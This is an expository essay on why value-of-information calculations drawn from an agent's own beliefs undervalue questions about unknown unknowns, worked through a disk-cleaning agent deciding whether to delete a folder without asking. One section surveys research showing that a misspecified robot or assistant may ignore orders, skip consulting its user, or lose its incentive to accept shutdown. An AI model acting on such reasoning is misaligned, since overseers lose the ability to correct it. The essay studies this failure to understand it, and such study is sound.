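# Why value of information computed from an agent's own beliefs misses unknown unknowns

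## How an agent puts a price on a question

In decision theory, the value of information (VOI) is the expected gain from choosing after hearing an answer instead of before. Statisticians and business analysts developed it in the middle of the twentieth century to settle practical questions, such as how much sampling a firm should pay for before making a decision. Designers of AI systems now use it to decide when a software agent should interrupt a person with a question and when it should continue working. The agent takes every probability in the calculation from its own beliefs. This is harmless when those beliefs are roughly right, but an agent that gives very low or zero probability to something that is in fact true or likely will calculate that an answer is nearly worthless in the cases where it most needs to ask.

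### Actions, states, payoffs and a prior

The agent must choose one action from a set. The world is in one of several states, which the agent does not control and may not know. Each pairing of an action with a state has a payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is. The agent also has a prior, which is the probability it gives each state before it asks anything. Its hypothesis space is the set of states to which it gives nonzero probability. An action's expected payoff is the average of its payoffs across the states, weighted by the probability of each state. The standard theory recommends the action with the highest expected payoff.

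A question adds a stage. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, a memoir of how the field began, lays the enlarged problem out as a tree with four moves: the agent picks an experiment (here, a question or no question), a result arrives, the agent picks an action, and the true state comes to light. Probabilities enter at the second move and the fourth, and the agent derives both from its prior with the help of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. So the prior does two jobs. It fixes how good each action will look after each answer, and it fixes how likely the agent thinks each answer is. The formula is

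VOI = Σₖ P(k) · maxₐ E[u(a, s) | k] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

where u(a, s) is the payoff of action a in state s, k runs over the possible answers, and P(k) is the chance the agent gives to hearing k. For the first term the agent finds the best action after each answer and averages the results over the answers. The second term is the expected payoff of the best action now. Write c for the question cost, meaning what one question costs in time, money or human attention. A query rule, which settles when the agent asks and when it acts, can then be very short: ask if VOI exceeds c.

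Perfect information reveals the state outright. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* used the example of a construction firm working out what it should pay to learn the lowest rival bid before submitting its own. No partial or unreliable report on the same states can be worth more than perfect information. Sample information, which Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer treated at length in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), is only evidence about the state, like the result of a test that sometimes errs. To value it, the agent also needs beliefs about how the answers depend on the states.

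### The folder

Suppose a software agent clearing disk space is deciding whether to delete a folder. Deleting it has a utility of 10 if the folder is disposable and −1000 if its owner needs it. Leaving it has a utility of 0 either way. The agent can ask the owner, who will answer truthfully, but asking reduces utility by 1. Let p be the agent's probability that the owner needs the folder.

If the agent does not ask, its expected payoff is 10(1 − p) − 1000p = 10 − 1010p for deleting the folder and 0 for leaving it. It therefore deletes the folder when p is below 10/1010, about 0.0099, and leaves it otherwise. If the agent asks first, it deletes the folder only if told that it is disposable, so its expected payoff is 10(1 − p). The VOI is the expected payoff with asking minus the expected payoff without asking, which is 1000p for p up to 10/1010 and 10(1 − p) above that.

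| p | Best action now | Expected payoff now | Expected payoff after the answer | VOI | With c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | delete | 9.495 | 9.995 | 0.5 | delete, no question |
| 0.005 | delete | 4.95 | 9.95 | 5 | ask |
| 10/1010 | either | 0 | 9.90 | 9.90 | ask |
| 0.05 | leave | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | ask |
| 0.5 | leave | 0 | 5 | 5 | ask |
| 0.95 | leave | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | leave, no question |

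The agent asks only when p lies between 0.001 and 0.9. VOI peaks at about 9.9, where the agent is indifferent between deleting and leaving. As *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out for problems of this form, the expected payoff of each action is a straight line in p, and the best the agent can do without asking is the upper envelope of those lines. Here the envelope falls steeply from 10 to 0 and then stays flat. The expected payoff after a truthful answer is a single straight line from 10 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1. VOI is the vertical gap between this line and the envelope, and it is widest at the kink, where the envelope reaches 0.

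In the two regions where the agent does not ask, it forgoes 10 if it is wrongly sure the owner needs the folder, but loses 1000 if it is wrongly sure the folder is disposable. Under this rule, the agent also asks many questions that turn out to make no difference. At p = 0.005, it gives up 1 to ask, although it expects the answer to leave its action unchanged 199 times in 200.

Suppose the owner is away and a colleague answers instead. The colleague is right nine times in ten, whether or not the owner needs the folder. At p = 0.005 the colleague's answer is worth about 3.5, against 5 for the owner's. At p = 0.2 it is worth nothing, while the owner's is worth 8. Even after the colleague calls the folder disposable, the chance that the owner needs it is still about 2.7 percent, which is too high to risk deletion. The agent would therefore leave the folder whatever the colleague said, and an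 answer has value only if it might change what the agent does.

Several recent designs for language-model agents apply the rule almost unchanged. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) weighs the expected gain from a clarifying question against the effort it demands of the user, and has the agent ask only when the gain is larger. Across a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 utility points where questions demanded a lot of effort. Unlike a fixed confidence threshold, the rule takes the stakes into account. At p = 0.05 the agent is 95 percent sure that the folder is disposable, and the question is worth 9.5. If a mistaken deletion meant a loss of only 10, the question would be worth 0.5 at the same confidence, and the agent would do better to go ahead without asking.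 *ToolGate* (2026) extends the reasoning to calls on external tools, which also use resources and may not change the result.

An agent that estimates a question's value from its own beliefs has to simulate the answers before it asks. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the agent samples a possible user intention from its current belief, simulates the reply that a user with that intention would give, updates on the reply, and scores the action it would then take. It never simulates an intention to which its belief gives no weight. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark in which a solver that has the true facts computes how much each missing fact can change the best decision. An agent in the middle of a task can't value questions this way because it has only its beliefs.

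### Good's theorem

In a three-page note of 1967, the British statistician I. J. Good proved that, under standard assumptions, an answer cannot have negative expected value before its cost is counted. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) recounts the puzzle behind the note. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good replied that the agent expects to choose better with more evidence. The Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson had published a close forerunner of Good's result in 1931, Frank Ramsey had sketched another in an unpublished manuscript, and Leonard Savage had proved a version in 1954.

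To prove this, let f(k, a) be the part of action a's expected payoff that comes from cases where the answer is k, which is the sum over states s of P(s) · P(k | s) · u(a, s). An agent that decides before hearing the answer must take the same action in every case, so the best it can get is maxₐ Σₖ f(k, a). An agent that decides after hearing the answer can choose a different action for each one, so it can get Σₖ maxₐ f(k, a). The second quantity cannot be smaller, because the agent could still take the same action after every answer. It is strictly larger unless one action is best after every answer. For the folder at p = 0.005, the values of f are as follows.

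| | Owner replies "disposable" | Owner replies "needed" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 9.95 | −5 | 4.95 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best action for each reply | 9.95 | 0 | 9.95 |

The value of information is the difference between 9.95 and 4.95, which is 5. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler quotes Savage's explanation that "the person is free to ignore the observation".

The argument requires the agent to believe with probability one that it will update on the result by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action by its revised beliefs. Skyrms states this condition in *The Value of Knowledge* and gives two examples of people who cannot meet it. A prisoner expects a parasite in his brain to make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes, and a compulsive loser updates correctly but then picks the worst act available. Either may have good reason to refuse free information.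 An agent at p = 0.005 that expected to mistake the owner's "disposable" for "needed" and vice versa would expect −5 from asking and 4.95 from deleting without asking. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) describes the theorem as a Bayesian agent's trust in a better-informed version of itself, though Skyrms's condition can hold even if that trust is misplaced.

Two further conditions apply. First, asking must not change the thing asked about. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello, told to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure. Second, the answer must not change how much the options are worth. In an example from Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader learns who the villain is before choosing between a crime novel and a biography, which spoils the novel. Both conditions hold for the folder, provided that c includes the owner's annoyance.

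A less familiar exception arises for agents that hold a range of probabilities and guard against the worst of them. Wheeler describes someone who will say only that Germany's chance of winning the next World Cup lies between 0.1 and 0.9. A bet pays one euro if a fair coin lands heads and Germany wins, or if it lands tails and Germany does not, and loses one euro otherwise. Before the toss, the chance of winning the bet is exactly one half, whatever Germany's chance is, so the bet is worth zero. After the toss, whichever side the coin lands on, the chance of winning the bet could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The worst case is now an expected loss of 80 cents, so a cautious bettor would pay 50 cents to get out. A cautious bettor who foresees this will decline a free look at the coin. Good's theorem therefore holds for agents with a single prior who maximise expected payoff, but does not automatically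 extend to cautious rules that use several priors.

Even where all the conditions hold, the theorem concerns an average. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, describes someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so this person stays in. The person then learns, correctly, that it is not raining. The average for going out rises to 10, so the person goes out, but it is windy and the payoff is 6 instead of the 8 from staying in. The theorem still holds because gains in other cases outweigh such losses on average, but that average is calculated from the agent's own probabilities. The theorem also guarantees only that VOI is never below zero. If a question costs 1, an agent whose VOI is between 0 and 1 does not ask it.

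### Three kinds of ignorance

An agent can fail to know whether the owner needs the folder in three ways, and the formula handles only one of them well.

Good, Howard and Raiffa built the theory for known uncertainty. For example, the agent might put p at 0.05 because about one in twenty folders of this sort has turned out to matter. The question is then worth 9.5, so the agent asks. The agent doesn't need to be sure of p. If it thinks p is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.099, the average is still 0.05, and only the average matters for a single decision with a truthful answer.

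A badly wrong probability is a different problem. Suppose the agent sets p at 0.0001 for a kind of folder that owners in fact need three times in ten. The possibility is in the hypothesis space, but its probability is wrong. The agent can still do the calculation, and it deletes the folder without asking. Errors in this direction are fairly common among people. When Raiffa and Schlaifer collected probability judgments from engineers and marketing specialists, the ranges that should have captured half of the true values captured about a third. That error is much milder than the one in this example, but it came from experts making judgments in their own field.

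In the remaining case, the agent gives the possibility no probability. For example, an agent might sort every folder it meets into caches, leftovers from old builds, and duplicates, all of them disposable. Its hypothesis space has no state in which somebody needs the folder. If the owner does need one, the agent is misspecified, meaning that its hypothesis space does not contain the truth. The owner's need is then an unknown unknown, a possibility that the agent gives no probability or has never represented. The formal theory does not cover this situation. Good's proof, as Torsell sets it out, assumes exhaustive hypotheses. Pettigrew builds the agent's beliefs from the possibilities the agent "entertains" and defines updating only for evidence to which the agent gave a probability above zero.

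An agent that lists the state "needed" but sets p to exactly 0 is in much the same position, since 1000p is then also 0. To fix this, it has to raise p, while an agent that never listed the state has to think of it.

The agent with p at 0.0001 and the agent with no state in which the folder matters both delete the folder without asking. Their behavior differs only if the owner first says that the folder matters. The first agent then corrects p to 1 and leaves the folder alone. The second gave that reply probability zero, so Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, and the theory does not settle what the agent should believe next.

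## Why a confidently wrong agent prices the question near zero

The agent that puts p at 0.0001 and the agent with no state in which the folder matters skip the question for the same reason. An answer benefits an agent only if it prevents a mistake, and each agent can estimate the chance of a mistake only from its own beliefs. That estimate is close to zero for the first agent and exactly zero for the second.

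### A ceiling on the value of any answer

Regret is the payoff of the best action in a given state minus the payoff of the action taken. Let a₀ be the action the agent would take without asking, and let r(s) be the regret of a₀ in state s. If a₀ is deleting the folder, r is 0 when the folder is disposable and 1000 when the owner needs it, because leaving the folder alone would have had a payoff of 0 instead of −1000.

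A perfect answer lets the agent recover r(s) in whichever state is the true one. Its value is therefore the average of r(s), weighted by the agent's probabilities, which is the agent's own expected regret. No other answer can be worth more, because it leaves some states open and the agent must pick a single action for all of them. So for every answer,

VOI ≤ Σₛ P(s) · r(s) ≤ q · L

where q is the probability the agent gives to all the states in which a₀ is not the best action, and L is the largest regret in any of them. In other words, q is the agent's own probability of being wrong. The true frequency of mistakes does not appear in the formula, so it can be as high as you like without raising the ceiling.

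*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through two cases in which an AI assistant is about to book an expensive hotel for its user. In the first, which comes from Stuart Russell, the assistant thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. By its estimate, the booking has a 40 percent chance of being a mistake, with an average loss of 20 if it is, so asking her first is worth 8. In the second, the range is −10 to 90. The chance of a mistake falls to 10 percent and the average loss to 5, so asking is worth only 0.5, raising the expected payoff from 40 to 40.5. The assistant calculates this value from its own beliefs, so it is still 0.5 even if she in fact hates the hotel.

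Higher stakes raise the ceiling, but only in proportion to q. At p = 0.0001, the loss from a wrongful deletion would have to exceed 10,000, ten times its actual size, before a question with a cost of 1 was worth asking. At p = 0, no finite loss would be enough.

### The folder: 0.1 against 200

Suppose the agent believes p = 0.0001 for a certain kind of folder, but owners need one in five of them. The table gives the expected payoff of each course of action before subtracting the question cost, first under the agent's belief and then under the true rate.

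| | Belief: 0.0001 | True rate: 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete without asking | 9.899 | −192 |
| Leave without asking | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then follow the owner's answer | 9.999 | 8 |
| Gain from asking instead of deleting | 0.1 | 200 |

The agent values the question at 0.1, which is less than its cost of 1, so it deletes the folder without asking. At the true rate, the question is worth 200. Both values are the regret of 1000 multiplied by a probability, so the agent underestimates the question's value by the same factor as the probability, 2000. Over a thousand such folders, it expects 0.1 wrongful deletions but will make about 200.

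Of the 200, 192 comes from avoiding a deletion based on a false belief, since an agent that knew the true rate would leave the folder and get 0 instead of −192. The other 8 comes from the answer itself, which lets the agent delete the four folders in five that are disposable. A well-calibrated agent, whose probabilities match the true frequencies, would leave the folder if it could not ask, so it would value the answer at 8. The false belief raises the real value of the question from 8 to 200 while lowering the agent's estimate of it from 8 to 0.1.

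More careful arithmetic would not help, because the agent's arithmetic is already correct. If owners really did need only one such folder in 10,000, the agent would do the same calculation and be right not to ask. Its estimate also doesn't have to be close to the truth for it to behave well. It would ask if p were just above 0.001, which is still almost 200 times too low.

### The same belief, used twice

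VOI can also be written as a sum over answers:

VOI = Σₖ P(k) · G(k)

Here G(k) is the gain the agent would expect from switching away from a₀, given its beliefs after hearing answer k. The agent's prior affects both P(k), the probability it assigns to hearing that answer, and G(k), its estimate of what the answer would be worth, so a false belief can distort the computed value of information through either term.

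When the agent considers asking the owner, who is truthful, it correctly judges that the reply "needed" would save it 1000. Its only mistake is the probability it assigns to that reply, which is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 5.

Now suppose the agent can ask only the colleague, who is right nine times in ten. The agent expects to hear "needed" about 10 percent of the time, mostly by mistake, while the true figure is 26 percent. It would make a much larger error in interpreting that answer, putting the chance that the owner needs the folder at only 0.0009 when it is really about 0.69. Since 0.0009 is well below the level at which the agent stops deleting, it would delete the folder anyway. It therefore assigns the colleague's answer zero value, although switching after each such warning would save about 689 on average. Forcing the agent to ask would not help, because it would attribute the warning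 to the colleague's unreliability and still delete the folder, having also paid for the question.

### The value of awareness

Quiggin (2013), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, similarly distinguishes between what an agent gains from knowing the risks and what it gains from an answer. He defines the value of awareness as the improvement in expected return when someone considers all possible states instead of only some. He proves that this value and the VOI add up to the same total for all convex choice sets that have the same best payoff in each state.

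His simplest case has two equally likely states. The decision maker picks a pair of payoffs, one for each state, from a symmetric set of available pairs. Let y* be the most that can be had in one state by giving up everything in the other, and let ȳ be the most that can be had in both at once. Someone who is aware of only one state goes for y* there, gets nothing in the other, and has a true expected return of y*/2. Someone who is aware of both but does not know which will occur chooses ȳ in each. Someone who finds out the state first gets y*. So

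value of awareness = ȳ − y*/2

VOI = y* − ȳ

and the sum is y*/2, because ȳ cancels. With y* = 2 the sum is 1. (A later line of the working paper prints y* = 1, which is a slip, since Quiggin's general formula then gives a half.)

How the total divides between awareness and information depends on the options. If gaining a unit in one state always means losing a unit in the other, ȳ is 1, awareness is worth nothing and information is worth 1. If the decision maker can get almost 2 in both states, awareness is worth almost 1 and information almost nothing, because anyone who has thought of both states can prepare for both.

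The same is true of the folder. Suppose the agent has a third option, moving the folder to an archive, with a payoff of 5 if the folder is disposable and 0 if the owner needs it. The confidently wrong agent still deletes, with a true expected payoff of −192. A calibrated agent now archives the folder and expects 4, so correcting the belief is worth 196 and the answer is worth 4. If archiving a disposable folder gives 9 instead, correcting the belief is worth 199.2 and the answer 0.8. The total stays at 200 because the archive option changes neither the payoff from deleting on a false belief nor the payoff with full information. In the last case, even a calibrated agent would archive the folder without asking, because the answer is worth less than the question cost. As the safe option improves, more of the benefit comes from knowing that there is a risk and less from asking about it.

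An agent can't use a low VOI as a sign that the value of awareness is high and that it should stop and think about what is missing. Quiggin computes both values from the full set of states, which the unaware agent cannot do. In his two-state case, the unaware person sees only one state, so they have nothing to ask about and would put the VOI at zero whatever the choice set. The VOI in the constant sum is the one an observer who can see both states would calculate.

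Unawareness does not always lead to a worse choice. Quiggin also considers someone who does not distinguish the two states and looks only at options with the same payoff in both. In the symmetric case this person chooses ȳ, as a fully aware person would, so awareness has no value. A disk-cleaning agent limited to such options would leave every folder alone.

### When the agent misreads the answer

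So far, hearing the owner's answer has always improved the agent's choice. But an agent with mistaken beliefs about the world may also draw the wrong conclusion from a true answer, which can leave it worse off.

Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, studies an agent that has a correct prior about every event it is aware of and clearly understands its actions and payoffs. The value of information to this agent can still be negative. This is because the possibilities it has in mind vary in a way that gives a clue to the true state, and the agent treats that clue asymmetrically. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent thinks about an owner's needs only when a file name, such as "thesis", prompts it to. It can take account of a prompt, but it cannot treat the absence of one as evidence, because that would require already having the possibility in mind.

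New information can also harm an agent that understands the new source perfectly but misreads its older ones. In an example from *Robustly Non-Harmful Information for Biased Learners* (Kornemann, 2026), an investor learns about two assets from a report on the first and a report on the average of both. She wrongly believes that reported returns on the first asset exceed what she can earn. Suppose the true returns are 10 and 5 percent, and she thinks the reports overstate the first by a quarter. She infers 8 for the first asset and, correctly, 5 for the second. She then receives a very precise report that the two returns add up to 15, and she understands it correctly. Her estimates add up to only 13. The report on the first asset seems to rule out a higher figure for it, so she adds the difference to the second. Her new estimates, about 7.9 and 7.1, have the right total, but each is further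 from the truth than before.

In Kornemann's model, an extra source cannot do harm if there is only one unknown quantity. With two or more, he proves that for any extra source there are background sources, and a way of misreading them, that make the extra source harmful. The misreading can be arbitrarily slight. An adviser who knows exactly how the receiver reads the background sources can design a safe extra source, but knowing exactly how those sources work is not enough to rule out harm. The receiver is convinced that her reading is correct, so she wants the report and would count it as an improvement. Her own VOI is therefore too high, while the disk-cleaning agent's is too low. Both errors arise because each agent computes VOI from its own faulty beliefs.

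Skyrms's prisoner had reason to refuse free information because he expected to misread it. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that every rational agent should allow for some chance of misreading, since people commit well-known fallacies and any physical system can malfunction. In one of Neth's examples, Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin, winning 1 if right and losing 2 if wrong, or decline. The bet is worth −1/2 by her present beliefs, so without further information she declines. If she sees the first toss, there is some probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy, become 90 percent sure that the second toss will land the other way, and take the bet. Looking is therefore worth −ε/2.

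In that case the first toss could not have helped her. Neth's second example uses a coin of unknown bias, so the first toss is informative. If Ann updates correctly, she will make a modest bet with an expected gain of 1/3. If she overreacts, she will make a reckless one with an expected loss of 2. (At the example's 90 percent confidence she would value the two bets equally, so she has to be slightly surer than that to prefer the reckless one.) She should refuse to look if she thinks the chance of overreacting is above 1/7. Neth also proves that any doubt of this kind makes information harmful for some set of options. Such doubt never raises the value of information, provided the misreading is not correlated with which action is best.

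An agent that doubts its own updating values the question less, and the effect is strongest where the agent is most confident. At p = 0.005, the question loses all its value if the agent thinks it has about a one in three chance of reversing the owner's reply. At p = 0.0001, a 1 percent chance is enough. To value the question more, the agent would have to doubt p itself.

### A wrong model of the person answering

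The agent interprets a reply using its beliefs about the person answering, and if those beliefs are wrong, a question can seem worthless to it even when p is exactly right. Suppose p is 0.005 and the owner is truthful, so asking is worth 5. But the agent believes that the owner calls six in ten disposable folders "needed" to be on the safe side. The reply "needed" would then raise the agent's probability that the folder is needed only to about 0.0083, which is still low enough that the agent would delete it. Neither reply would change what the agent does, so it calculates a VOI of zero and does not ask.

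An agent that trusts answers too much will instead overvalue asking. At p = 0.05 the agent values a truthful answer at 9.5. But if the owner replies in a hurry and calls needed folders disposable three times in ten, then by the true frequencies, asking and following the reply has an expected payoff of −5.5, against 0 for leaving the folder alone without asking. In *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025) analyse a learner that assumes every outcome it sees from an expert resulted from the best possible action. If the expert makes only occasional mistakes, the learner may still find the truth, though more slowly. But enough misleading outcomes from an adversarial expert will leave it "confidently wrong" about the world.

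The same difficulty appeared early in research on robots that take orders. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) traced a robot's incentive to accept correction to its uncertainty about what it should be maximising, and left the effect of a wrong model to future work. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, then considered a robot that infers a person's preferences from her orders and does whatever is best by its estimate. Such a robot never follows an order that no preference in its hypothesis space would make optimal. Suppose it represents three actions by the pairs (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and assumes that she values some weighted sum of the two numbers. The third action is best if the weights add up to more than zero, and the first is best if they add up to less, so the second is never uniquely best. If she orders the second action for a reason that the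 two numbers leave out, the robot treats the order as a mistake. Robots that lacked some of the features the person cared about were less obedient than they should have been, while robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, concluded more generally that an error in the agent's prior or its model of reward can remove its incentive to follow a shutdown instruction.

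Some designs deliberately give such orders less weight. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a robot estimates how well a human correction fits its hypotheses and learns less from one that fits badly. This greatly reduced unintended learning when the correction was irrelevant to the robot's task. But a disk-cleaning agent with the same design might also give less weight to the reply "needed", because none of its hypotheses could explain it.

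The value of asking depends on whether the assistant must obey the user's reply or can decide for itself after hearing it. In the hotel case with the range from −10 to 90, Neth adds a small chance that the reply does not reflect what the user really wants. If the assistant must obey, asking becomes worse than booking outright once that chance passes about 1.2 percent. If it can choose freely, asking never lowers its expected payoff, but at 2 percent it would book the hotel whatever she said. Arguably, an assistant should treat unreliable instructions this way. Neth accepts this reasoning if the prior is reasonable, but replies that with a strange prior it "can look really bad". Making the assistant uncertain and deferential was meant to avoid the need to specify the user's preferences correctly in advance, but a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard to specify.

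In the folder example, suppose the agent puts p at 0.0001 when the true rate is 0.2, and that it can commit itself to doing whatever the colleague says. Under the agent's beliefs, committing would lower its expected payoff from 9.90 to 8.99, so it would refuse even if asking were free. At the true rate, committing would raise the expected payoff from −192 to −12.8.

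## Why more experience often fails to correct the error

An agent that puts p at 0.0001 when owners need one folder in five will wrongly delete about 200 folders in every thousand. If the agent sees the results of its deletions, it usually corrects an error this large. Suppose it assigns a probability of one in a billion to the hypothesis that owners need a fifth of these folders, and the rest to the hypothesis that they need one in 10,000. Each needed folder it learns about multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 2000, and each disposable one multiplies them by about 0.8. After twenty folders, four of them needed, the odds are about 450 to 1 for the higher rate.

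But the agent has to find out which folders their owners needed. Owners may complain somewhere the agent doesn't look, and each question it asks them reduces its payoff by 1. The belief that makes a single question seem worthless also makes testing that belief seem pointless.

### Ignoring data that seem useless

Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, study a person who has all the data she needs but doesn't look at the part that would correct her. (Gagnon-Bartsch, in *Publications*, lists the working paper as "revise and resubmit" at the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.) They assume that her actions don't affect what she could observe, that she can look up any past record, and that attention takes almost no effort. Her only mistake is a prior that gives no weight to the truth. With full attention, she would eventually discover any of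 the errors they consider.

An attentional strategy consists of a rule for what the agent notices in the history so far and a rule for choosing an action given what she has noticed. The strategy is sufficient if, by her own model, she expects to do no worse with it than with any other, including one in which she notices everything. It is minimal if no coarser rule for noticing would also be sufficient.

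In their main example, a patient with a cold decides whether to take a medicine. Suppose a quick recovery is worth 10 to her, the medicine costs 2, and in truth she recovers quickly half the time with or without it. She is unsure how well the medicine works but certain that she never recovers quickly without it. She therefore tracks the colds she treats, learns correctly that half of them clear up quickly, and concludes that each dose is worth 5. She can also see how an acquaintance who always makes the opposite choice fares, so the data available to her are complete. The untreated colds would show her that the medicine does nothing, but she ignores them because she thinks she already knows how they turn out.

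Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues test whether such an error lasts by comparing two probabilities of everything the person has noticed:

P(nₜ | π) / P(nₜ | π*)

Here nₜ is what she has noticed by period t, π is her model and π* is the true model. If there is some chance that this ratio falls towards zero as the data accumulate, her model is attentionally unstable, and they assume that she will abandon it. Otherwise it is attentionally stable. The patient's model is stable because it predicts the treated colds, which are all she tracks, as well as the true model does.

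To act on her model, a person only ever needs to notice which actions it currently makes optimal. If she notices no more than she needs to, she also never notices an event that she thought impossible. For example, an agent whose model has no state in which a folder matters would have to divide by zero to update on the owner's complaint. But it may never attempt this update, because it has no reason to distinguish the complaint from any other log entry. A complete archive would not help, because an error that is stable without the archive is still stable with it. Handing the decision to an algorithm that applies the same wrong model makes matters worse, because the person then has no need to examine the data at all.

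### Incidental learning

People sometimes discover an error through data they gathered for another reason. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call this incidental learning. Their example draws on Steven Levitt's 2016 study of a bagel seller, an economist by training, who chose sensible quantities but persistently set the wrong prices. Levitt found the pricing error in the seller's records.

A seller has to add up his profits, if only for the tax office. If he is wrong about demand at the price he charges, he will eventually see that his profits don't match his forecasts. Similarly, a disk-cleaning agent might read requests to restore deleted folders because it needs to forecast how full the disk will be next month, and so discover that owners want one deleted folder in five back. But if the seller is wrong only about demand at a higher price that he never charges, his profits will match his forecasts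 indefinitely, even if the higher price would earn more.

Knowing less at the start can therefore be an advantage. Suppose the seller knows that demand is low but is wrong about the best price for low demand. He has no reason to study past sales. A consultant who shares his mistake, but doesn't know whether demand is high or low, has to compare sales at both prices, and she finds that they don't match what she expects for either level of demand. An experiment by Esponda and co-authors gives some support for this. They gave people a repeated prediction problem in which many give too little weight to how common something is (base-rate neglect). People who had to learn the underlying probabilities from experience corrected themselves more often than people who were told them.

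The size of the loss has little to do with whether the person discovers the error. For any wrong model, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues construct a decision problem in which the error is stable and causes an arbitrarily large loss. If the model does not rule out anything that can really happen, they can also construct a problem in which the error causes no loss and the person still discovers it, for example one in which she is paid to recite the whole history. So the disk-cleaning agent's loss of 199 per folder, compared with asking, does not by itself make a correction more likely.

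### Which errors last

Some wrong models are stable whatever the person's options and payoffs, as long as the decision problem stays the same from one period to the next. These include models that leave out a possible outcome, as the patient's does, and models that leave out a variable that helps predict outcomes, such as the type of infection when someone is deciding whether to take antibiotics. Models that leave no uncertainty are also stable.

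Models that draw too many distinctions are less likely to last than models that draw too few. Someone who suspects that a remedy works better for some people than for others has a reason to record whom it helped, and the records will eventually show that the distinction makes no difference. But someone who overlooks a distinction that matters never sorts the data by it. A less accurate model can also outlast a more accurate one. A patient who is certain that her chance of quick recovery without medicine is 0, when it is really 1/2, has a stable model. If she instead thinks the chance is either 1/8 or 1/4, she is less wrong, but in some decision problems she will track untreated colds to find out which, and learn that it is neither.

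Unknown unknowns are omissions by definition, and errors of omission tend to persist. The agent that sorts every folder into caches, build leftovers and duplicates has this kind of error, and is less likely to correct itself than an agent that wrongly suspects that fifty file attributes matter.

The theory assumes that people can ignore a remarkable amount. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues concede that people would notice a mushroom cloud even if they had never imagined one. Their claim is mainly about patterns that emerge over many cases, none of which is startling alone. A program that reads only certain fields of a log may fit this assumption better than a person does.

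### When the agent sees only the results of its own actions

The patient could have looked at the untreated colds. Often, though, an agent gets evidence about an option only by trying it. *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) analyses such an agent, whose prior gives zero probability to the truth. In the paper's example, a seller can charge a low, middle or high price. She considers two hypotheses about demand, both wrong, and the profits she observes are noisy. The average profits, on a scale chosen to simplify the algebra, are as follows.

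| | Low price | Middle price | High price |
|---|---|---|---|
| If demand is sensitive to price | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| If demand is insensitive to price | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| In truth | −1.3 | −0.3 | −1.3 |

When the seller is fairly sure that demand is insensitive to price, she charges the high price. Her average profit of −1.3 is closer to the −3 predicted by the other hypothesis than to the 1 predicted by hers, so she gradually comes to favour the other hypothesis. If she becomes confident enough in it to charge the low price, the profits she sees there lead her back towards the first hypothesis. She learns nothing from charging the middle price, because both hypotheses predict the same profit there.

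A seller who cares little about the future ends up charging the middle price, and her beliefs stop changing. A sufficiently patient seller experiments forever, because her wrong model leads her to overestimate how much she would gain from finding out which hypothesis is right. The middle price is in fact the best, so she loses an average of 1 per period by continuing to search. Patience normally corrects too little exploration, though. In the same model, if one of the hypotheses is true and experimenting is informative, a patient enough agent will settle on the best action.

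A choice between a safe and a risky option can go wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose the safe option gives a reward of 4, and the agent believes the risky one gives either 10 or 0 on average, when its true average is 4.9. Because 4.9 is closer to 0 than to 10, the evidence favours the pessimistic hypothesis, and the agent is certain to give up the risky option eventually, although it is the better one. After that, it observes nothing that could change its mind. Deleting without asking is just as uninformative for the disk-cleaning agent if complaints never reach it. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) shows more generally that such learning can settle only on an action that is optimal under the hypotheses that best fit the data the action produces.

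Fudenberg and colleagues argue that the seller may not become suspicious even after many reversals, because when profits are noisy, no sequence of results flatly contradicts her model. They say their analysis covers the period before she deliberately tests the model and rejects it.

### Dogmatic priors

An agent can fail to learn even if the true environment is among its hypotheses. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, gives some probability to every computable environment and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that some priors still make it follow an arbitrary policy and never explore.

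Rewards in their proof lie between 0 and 1. They take any computable policy, such as "always delete, never ask", and define an environment they call hell. As long as the agent follows the policy, hell behaves exactly as the agent would ordinarily expect the world to. After the first deviation, the reward is 0 forever. They then construct a prior that gives hell probability 1/(1 + ε), where ε is a small positive number, and gives the remaining weight to the agent's ordinary prior.

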